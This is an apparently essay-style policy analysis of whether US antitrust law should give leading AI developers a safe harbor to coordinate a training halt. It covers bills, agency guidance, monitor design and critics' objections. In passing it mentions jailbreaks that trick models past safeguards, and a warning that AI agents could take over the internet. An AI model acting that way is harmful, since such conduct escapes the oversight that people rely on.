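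The five developers would find it harder to prove their purpose. The bill requires an "exclusive" purpose, but allows an "insubstantial part" of the action to serve others. Each company would save the cost of a training run, and the leader would keep its lead. A plaintiff's lawyers would look for internal messages that welcomed those benefits.

The bill's exemption is an affirmative defense, so a company would have to prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and solely for the purpose the bill allows. Courts usually decide such questions after the two sides have exchanged documents. The bill would therefore improve a company's chances of winning, but it might not spare it the years of litigation that its lawyers fear.

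The bill would also make it safer for rivals to include inspections and penalties in their agreement. Under current law, those terms help to prove a conspiracy, but a company that qualified for the exemption could admit that it had signed a contract with its rivals. Strict inspections might even help it in court, as evidence that the companies cared about safety and not just about spending less.

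The exemption also covers state antitrust laws that are consistent with the federal ones. The bill takes its definition of antitrust laws from the 2015 cybersecurity act and adds that laws are consistent to the extent that they don't conflict. State attorneys general would probably dispute what counts as a conflict, but the sponsors evidently meant to protect companies from most state antitrust claims.

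### Notice, injunctions and a gap in the text

Before a coordinated delay begins, the companies must notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing, describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They don't need the department's approval or have to wait for a reply, so the five developers could send their notice on December 31 and stop training on January 1.

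The U.S. Senate bill also keeps the notice secret and lets the department use it only when seeking an injunction, so companies can be more candid about a dangerous model. But the government wouldn't tell subscribers and other developers about the halt, and a secret halt is hard to distinguish from a cartel.

The attorney general could ask a court to block the agreement even if the companies had proved their defense. The government would have to show that the halt was reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall. One covered risk is that China develops AI that threatens national security, so an administration that opposed the halt could argue that six months without American training would bring this closer. The companies would then need good evidence about the length of the American lead. If it was seven months, they could argue that they would still be ahead when the halt ended. The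 government could reply that nobody knows the lead that precisely.

The sponsors' summary lists price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts and monopolization as conduct that stays illegal. In the bill itself, that restriction applies only to sharing information and assistance, not to agreements to delay or limit AI.

The omission probably matters little for price-fixing, because an agreement on subscription prices isn't a way of delaying or limiting AI. Its effect on boycotts and market division is less clear. If the developers all refused to serve a customer they suspected of distillation, they would be limiting the use of AI, but this would also look like a boycott. The sponsors may have left the restriction out to allow this. But a company might also describe an agreement to stay out of a rival's market as a limit on deployment. It would still have to prove that its exclusive purpose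 was to reduce a covered risk, so the exemption wouldn't automatically legalize such deals.

### How the exemption grew, and where it stands

The exemption became much broader in a little over a year. Felstead quotes a May 2025 draft by the Law Reform Institute, which later advised the bill's sponsors. The draft protected only the exchange of information and assistance about the risks of frontier models.

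Schiff and Banks went further in an amendment to the annual defense bill, printed in full in the Congressional Record of July 13, 2026. The amendment protected companies that exchanged information to coordinate a delay, but didn't mention agreements. Under that wording, the five developers could have safely discussed a halt but might have broken the law by agreeing to one. The bill the senators introduced ten days later explicitly covers agreements.

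Neither version is known to have become law. Bob Latta and George Whitesides, with seven other members of both parties, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which went to the Judiciary Committee the same day. In late August, FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation, listed no further action.

The defense bill looked like a faster route because Congress passes one every year. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the bill earlier that year. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version, but in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had done so, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption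 Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had meanwhile asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown.

### New guidance from the agencies

In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on collaborations between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. The guidelines described "safety zones", in which the agencies would presume a collaboration lawful. One zone covered companies with a combined market share of no more than 20%. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it.

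With five frontier developers, two could have worked together under the research rule because three others would remain, but a halt by all five would leave no others. The safety zones also didn't apply to agreements that are illegal per se, so the old guidelines wouldn't have protected a pause. The guidelines did reassure companies about milder cooperation, however, and the agencies withdrew them without a replacement.

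On February 23, 2026, the agencies asked the public whether to write new guidance. *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* (Abbott, 2026) proposed safe harbors for four kinds of AI collaboration: research, infrastructure such as data centers, technical and safety standards, and information sharing on privacy and data portability. Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel now at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group, argued that unclear rules discourage useful projects and that the public never sees the products it loses as a result.

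Abbott would leave "naked" agreements on output outside the safe harbors, so the five developers' halt would get no protection. Joint safety tests would qualify, and so might a short delay during the tests if it was necessary for them. Abbott also recommends firewalls and independent administrators to keep competitors from seeing each other's sensitive information.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which also favors free markets, asked for a safe harbor specifically for AI safety and security, covering both unreliable behavior by models and attacks on them. It hoped cooperation within the industry would reduce the need for heavy regulation. It pointed out that the agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity deals with technical details such as threat signatures and IP addresses, and doesn't adequately cover newer problems such as jailbreaks, in which users trick a model into ignoring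 its safeguards. But it endorsed Abbott's exclusions, including the one for naked agreements on output.

The agencies had issued no guidance on AI security by August 4, according to Just Security. Guidance would not bind private plaintiffs or the states, and a later administration could withdraw it, as happened in 2024.

### Felstead's options

Felstead suggests that Congress could amend the research act to cover pauses. Companies would have to show that a pause reduced a specific risk and agree on it through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. Felstead also suggests a new exemption modeled on the 2015 cybersecurity act, new agency guidelines, and a Justice Department invitation for AI companies to request business reviews.

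Amending the research act would be a modest change to a familiar law, but it might not protect a pause. Courts would judge the pause under the rule of reason, and the Supreme Court held in the engineers' case that a judge applying that rule may not consider whether competition is dangerous. The five developers could still lose after a full trial, although they would owe only single damages if they had notified the agencies. Congress would also have to tell courts to count the reduction in risk as a benefit. The Schiff-Banks bill avoids this problem because a court that accepted the companies' defense would not weigh the halt's effect on competition.

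| Safe harbor | What it covers | Protection | Would it cover a six-month halt? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Plans submitted to the Justice Department | From the Justice Department, for now | Unlikely | Available |
| FTC advisory opinion | Plans submitted to the FTC | From the FTC, until it withdraws the opinion | Unlikely | Available |
| Research and production act | Joint research and production, and standards bodies | No per se rule; single damages after notice | Probably not | In force |
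| Cybersecurity act of 2015 | Sharing threat information and assistance | From government and private suits | No | Extended to September 30, 2026 |
| Section 708 | Supervised agreements for national defense | From federal and state claims, including private ones | Possibly, if the president wanted one | In force |
| Airport meetings | Flight cuts at crowded airports | Airlines deal with the FAA, not one another | No | In force |
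| Schiff-Banks bill | Sharing risk information, and agreements to delay or limit AI | From most antitrust claims, but the attorney general can seek an injunction | Yes, if the companies prove their purpose | Introduced July 2026 |
| New guidelines, as Abbott and the Competitive Enterprise Institute propose | Joint research, standards, and safety and security work | From the Justice Department and FTC only | No | Agencies asked for comments in February 2026 |
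| Felstead's amendment to the research act | Time-limited pauses tied to a specific risk | No per se rule; single damages after notice | Yes, but the companies could still lose | Proposal |

None of these would protect the developers from European competition law. Felstead suggests studying the EU's block exemptions, which automatically approve certain agreements between competitors. The exemption for joint research doesn't cover agreements meant to limit output, so the developers would need to rely on Article 101(3) or persuade the European Commission to write a new exemption.

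### Conditions for a narrow pause safe harbor

The Schiff-Banks bill is the best starting point for a safe harbor because it already covers agreements to stop training. But it has no expiry date, no requirement that anyone check that the companies have stopped, and no right for other developers to join. Congress could add all three protections, mostly by borrowing from existing laws.

**Trigger.** Almost any frontier model could help with a cyberattack, so the bill's current wording would let companies stop nearly whenever they liked. Felstead would limit protection to specific triggers, such as a newly discovered vulnerability or dangerous capability. A stricter rule could require a model to fail a test published in advance and an independent tester to confirm the result. That would also make it harder for a company that is behind to start a pause just to catch up. The halt should cover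 only training likely to produce the same danger.

**Government notice.** Companies may need to stop within days, so a halt that required approval could come too late. They could stop as soon as they notify the Justice Department and the FTC, which would then have 30 days to object. If neither agency objected, courts could presume that the companies had acted for a proper purpose, which might end a weak lawsuit early. To let customers know about the halt, the agencies should publish a summary of each notice without details that would help an attacker.

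An **independent monitor** has to check the companies' computing records so that competitors don't see one another's research. At airport meetings, each airline makes its offers to the FAA. An AI monitor could similarly receive each developer's records and tell the others only whether that developer had complied. The monitor should own no shares in the companies, and the government should approve its appointment. It would also declare when a model had passed the test, so that rivals didn't decide together when to resume.

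The bill's restriction on price-fixing, market division and boycotts should also apply to coordinated delays, with a narrow exception for refusing to serve customers who distill models. Developers may be tempted to raise prices during a halt, since no rival is about to release a better model. Each developer should remain free to set its own prices but shouldn't discuss its prices or costs with the others. Employees who negotiate the halt should have no part in setting prices.

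Membership should be open on the same terms to any developer capable of a covered training run, as any scheduled airline can attend an airport meeting. Members shouldn't be allowed to punish outsiders, for example by persuading cloud providers to refuse them chips. xAI could therefore decline to join and keep training. The others could protect themselves by agreeing that the halt begins only when every developer near the frontier has signed, and ends if one of them leaves.

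**Expiry date.** Each halt could last up to 90 days and be renewed only if a new test showed that the danger remained. The five developers would therefore need one renewal to stop for six months. Ninety days is about the longest halt that a cautious government would allow while China is perhaps seven months behind. The law could expire after five years, as agreements under section 708 do. It should still protect any halt that began before it expired, because otherwise few companies would sign an agreement in the law's last few months.

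## Would a safe harbor protect the public or the leading companies?

AI companies asked the government for more than a narrow safe harbor. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that rivals would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate their pace, as Stan reports. By early October, companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360. Anthropic had earlier asked regulators only for guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation were already legal.

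David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, responded to Amodei's essay within a day. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks told the two companies they were the frontier and should go ahead and slow down. He also told them to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop demanding an approval process that would override product liability.

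The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, spoke two days later at Georgetown University. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, quotes him as saying that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. By October, the administration was calling the request "moat-digging". (Investors call an advantage that keeps competitors out a moat.)

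None of these remarks formally settled the matter. Sacks's council only gives advice. Ferguson gave a personal opinion and noted that Trump would set federal AI policy. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that another senior US official said in September that enforcers needed to hear more about safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. Congress could pass an exemption that the administration disliked, though the president could veto it.

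OpenAI was still proposing agreements at the end of November. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want AI developers to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards required before each increase. Without an exemption, that could carry as much antitrust risk as an agreed pause. The German carmakers paid large fines for a comparable agreement on how well their cars would clean exhaust.

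### Who gains if the leaders stop together?

Regulatory capture happens when a dominant company shapes the rules that are supposed to restrain it. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* accuses Amodei of this, arguing that heavier regulation would entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors.

Ferguson's version of the charge is more precise because it concerns the companies' requests for both an antitrust exemption and regulation. If the five developers stopped under an exemption and nothing else changed, their models would age and their prices might rise, which would give a sixth company a good reason to enter the market. The threat of new competitors limits what most cartels can do. But if the law also required an expensive license to train a large model, the sixth company might never enter. Ferguson described the regulations the companies wanted as barriers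 that would "insulate their incumbency from challenge".

Amodei wrote in his essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This sentence is poor evidence of whether Anthropic mainly wants safety or protection from competition. Critics can read it as describing a cartel in which every company keeps its market position, but a company that will stop only if its rivals do needs that assurance whatever its motives.

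The economist Alex Tabarrok takes the opposite view, that the leading companies would lose the most by slowing down. They could lose their lead, and their investors have paid for growth that depends on better models.

Ferguson and Tabarrok can both be right, because the effect depends on which companies stop. A leader can lose its lead if it stops while a follower continues, but keeps it if both stop. An exemption covers only companies that choose to sign an agreement, so it protects the leaders' position only if the followers sign too or if something else, such as a licensing law, restricts them.

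*Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, refused to join the push for pacing in September, citing liability and competition. The right to refuse protects a company that is behind, because it can keep training if it expects an agreement to lock it into last place. It can also prevent a halt if the other companies won't stop while Meta continues. *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* (Hoffman, 2026) compares the proposed pact to the oil exporters' organization that limits production to support prices. Hoffman doubts that the pact will form, because Zuckerberg doesn't want to join and tech executives seem to compete by instinct. If Hoffman is right, an antitrust exemption would probably produce neither a cartel nor a halt.

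Amodei had already answered the general charge of regulatory capture in August, when Sacks accused him of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans wait in line for driver's licenses. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei said the matter was complicated because it depends on what a regulation contains, and that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies.

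Some of Amodei's proposals clearly benefit Anthropic, though *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) goes too far in saying that they all do. The legal wait of 60 to 90 days that he later recommended would mostly burden the leading companies, including Anthropic. Tighter controls on chips and distillation would burden Anthropic's competitors. Requiring every developer to admit evaluators would add little burden for Anthropic, since it already has them.

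Developers of open-weight models have a separate complaint. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that companies with closed models stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open ones, and critics including Sacks say this could amount to capture. The closed-model companies do have a commercial motive, because open models such as Z.ai's are much cheaper. Amodei replies that once a developer has released a model's weights, it can no longer revoke access or update the safeguards. Supporters of open models don't dispute this but regard it as an advantage, because no single company can then control who uses the model.

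An exemption for a halt would give the companies that stopped a new reason to lobby against open models, because outsiders could keep improving a downloaded model while the companies' closed models stayed the same. The exemption itself wouldn't restrict open models directly.

### If a company can slow down alone, why does it need an agreement?

Sacks wrote that the easiest way for Anthropic and OpenAI not to build superintelligence was to "agree not to build it". Taken literally, this is bad legal advice, because a presidential adviser's encouragement would not protect the two companies from antitrust liability, just as officials' encouragement did not protect the oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum*. Sacks presumably meant that each company should decide for itself, which antitrust law allows.

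Anthropic decided on its own to delay its next training run by six weeks. But, as in Gan's model, one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule would. Axios quoted Leo Gao, who works on OpenAI's technical staff and signed the July petition, as saying, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

Sacks answers that product liability and market pressure already give companies reasons to be careful. If a model causes harm, the victims can sue its developer. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor who wants stronger safety laws and opposes an exemption, also relies heavily on liability. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), Teachout credits lawsuits with making cars safer and forcing drug companies to disclose risks that regulators had missed. Teachout also argues that investors won't fund a product that could bring ruinous claims.

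Teachout also warns that an antitrust exemption would help destroy the power of liability. Her warning is plausible for an agreed safety standard. To show that a product was defective, plaintiffs often point to a safer design that a rival sells. If every developer promises to take the same precautions and no more, plaintiffs lose that comparison. The objection has less force against a short halt that leaves each company free to improve its safeguards.

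But liability does little to deter companies from risking a catastrophe, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of an accident that would do $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $10 billion, so it bears no more than a tenth of the risk it creates. If the accident might also kill the company's customers and shareholders, and the judges who would hear the case, the threat of a lawsuit adds very little deterrence.

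Investors haven't behaved quite as Teachout predicts, either. Anthropic went public in November, two months after Amodei warned that AI agents might soon be able to take over the entire internet, and people bought the shares. They may have doubted the warning or decided that the possible profits outweighed it. Constantin notes that from December 9, 2026, the European Union treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so victims don't have to prove the maker was careless. If European liability leads developers to delay models or add safeguards, Sacks and Teachout will have better evidence.

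### Could supervised talks replace an exemption?

Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao work at the Open Markets Institute, a research group that campaigns against monopolies. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), they call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse and propose structured safety talks as a stopgap "until real leadership arrives in Washington".

Talks could achieve a good deal without an exemption, since developers could compare test results, report accidents and agree on how to measure a dangerous capability. Miller sees room in existing law for this kind of joint safety work. The companies' lawyers would have less to fear if an official attended the talks and kept a transcript.

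A halt requires more than talk, because each company wants to know that its rivals will stop and that they will be caught if they don't. A Google executive might learn at a meeting that OpenAI is worried about the same capability, but not whether OpenAI will still be training in March. If the executive asked, the meeting would start to look like a negotiation to restrict output, and an official attending it couldn't waive other people's right to sue.

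Talks modeled on the airport meetings would avoid this problem only if an agency had the power to order a halt and was willing to use it. In the autumn of 2026, the federal officials best placed to chair such talks belonged to an administration that had no interest in a slowdown. This is presumably the lack of leadership that Hanley and Rao have in mind. State officials could chair the talks instead, but they cannot suspend federal antitrust law.

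Supervised talks are therefore worth trying whether or not Congress grants an exemption, and they may be all that joint testing requires. They would also help show whether antitrust law is a real obstacle, because developers who still refused to share safety information after officials had approved it would seem to be using the law as an excuse.

### What antitrust experts told the Chamber of Commerce

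On November 17, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published anonymous answers from antitrust experts to a question about companies that agree, for safety reasons, to slow or coordinate the rollout of new AI capabilities. The question offered two positions. One was that no exemption is needed because existing law can already distinguish genuine safety cooperation from a naked restraint. The other was that an exemption or guidance would help because such agreements carry obvious legal risk whatever their motive.

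Six of the seven experts whom the Chamber quoted opposed an exemption, but four of those six wanted or welcomed guidance from the antitrust agencies. The seventh thought that explicit coordination needed either an exemption or guidance, to avoid a slippery slope.

The experts' reasons varied more than their conclusions. One thought developers had already shown they lacked the incentive to keep the world safe, and wanted the government to regulate AI before it caused harm. Another thought a standard-setting organization could deal with safety under existing law. A third warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition. Two doubted that Congress would write a good exemption, and one of them wasn't confident in the current antitrust agencies either.

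The canvass is weak evidence of what antitrust experts in general believe. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the contributors and did not report how many had answered. It says they come from across the political spectrum. Since the Chamber often argues against aggressive antitrust enforcement, it is unlikely to have picked them for their hostility to business.

The answers are also weak evidence of what the experts think about a six-month halt, because the question concerned the rollout of new capabilities and didn't mention training. An expert who trusts existing law to permit "legitimate cooperation" may be thinking of joint tests and assume that a halt would, and should, remain illegal. One contributor did point out that the engineers' case arguably prevents agencies and courts from weighing safety against lost competition. That expert favored guidance, partly because agencies can easily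 amend or withdraw it. But guidance can't overrule the Supreme Court, and a company that has signed a six-month agreement won't want guidance that a new administration can withdraw in the third month.

The slowness of the existing procedures is another weakness, and one expert asked for "prompt (!)" replies from the agencies.

### Should companies set the pace at all?

Karpf objects to the September proposals mainly because they rely on the AI industry to regulate itself. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to commercial ambition. Karpf would rather the government use the powers it has, and cites former FTC chair Lina Khan, who argues that the commission could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm.

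Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who does similar work beside its staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for a job there, while one who earns the same depends on the industry's money. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at Enron, a client that paid it well. The comparison is a little unfair to METR, which published an unwelcome finding about Anthropic's early warning threshold in November. But a halt would put evaluators under far more pressure, since a single report could make a company lose its lead. Congress could reduce the problem by charging every developer a fee, which the government would use to hire the monitors.

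Teachout objects to concentrating power in any single body, because a company that captured one new federal AI agency would capture the whole system, but would struggle to capture fifty state attorneys general and every private plaintiff. On this view, the Schiff-Banks bill is a step backward, because it would shut out most private and state antitrust claims and leave it to the US attorney general to object to a bad agreement. Law360 reports that Europe's top antitrust enforcer also distrusts a solution designed by the leading companies, arguing that competition between AI developers reduces the risk.

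The obvious reply to Karpf and Teachout is that enforcing existing law doesn't stop a training run. Liability and consumer protection law mostly deal with harm a product has caused or is about to cause its users, and no federal agency has clear authority to order a general halt. Amodei asked Congress for binding rules in November. Until Congress acts, the companies can slow down separately or risk an illegal agreement. A safe harbor would let them agree to slow down legally. Critics fear that it would also make Congress less likely to act, because legislators could cite the private agreement as proof that someone was dealing with the problem. The cigarette companies' offer to stop advertising on television didn't have that effect, since Congress passed its own ban, but that is only one case.

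### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Share prices could help to answer one factual question in this dispute, whether a joint halt would enrich the leading companies. Economists studied tobacco shares around the ban on television advertising, and they could do the same for AI companies on days when an exemption unexpectedly gains or loses support in Congress. If Anthropic's shares rose on good news for the exemption while Meta's fell, that would suggest investors expect a halt to favor the leaders. Anthropic's shares rose 8% on the day it announced its own delays, which is suggestive, but that is a single day and the company announced several other things at once.

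Whether developers can achieve enough by slowing down separately depends partly on how much others speed up or slow down when one company holds back, which outside evaluators could measure. If the agencies approved some joint tests, whether the companies then ran them would help show whether antitrust law prevents safety cooperation.

Evidence won't settle who should have the authority. Two people could agree that a six-month halt would prevent a great deal of harm with little loss to subscribers. One might still object to five chief executives deciding when the public gets a better model, while the other might object more strongly to giving that power to the government. Better data on training runs wouldn't resolve the disagreement between Sacks, who distrusts an approval process run by officials, and Karpf, who distrusts one run by companies. Similarly, both sides of the debate over open-weight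 models accept that nobody can recall the weights, but they disagree about whether anyone should be able to.

Under a safe harbor, Congress would decide which dangers justify a halt and how long it may last, and the companies would decide whether to have one. Stricter rules on the trigger, the monitor and the expiry date would leave less for the companies to decide and weaken the objection about capture. Karpf's objection would remain even under the strictest rules, because a company could still choose to keep training. An industry-wide order would remove that choice, and the companies wouldn't need an antitrust exemption to obey it.
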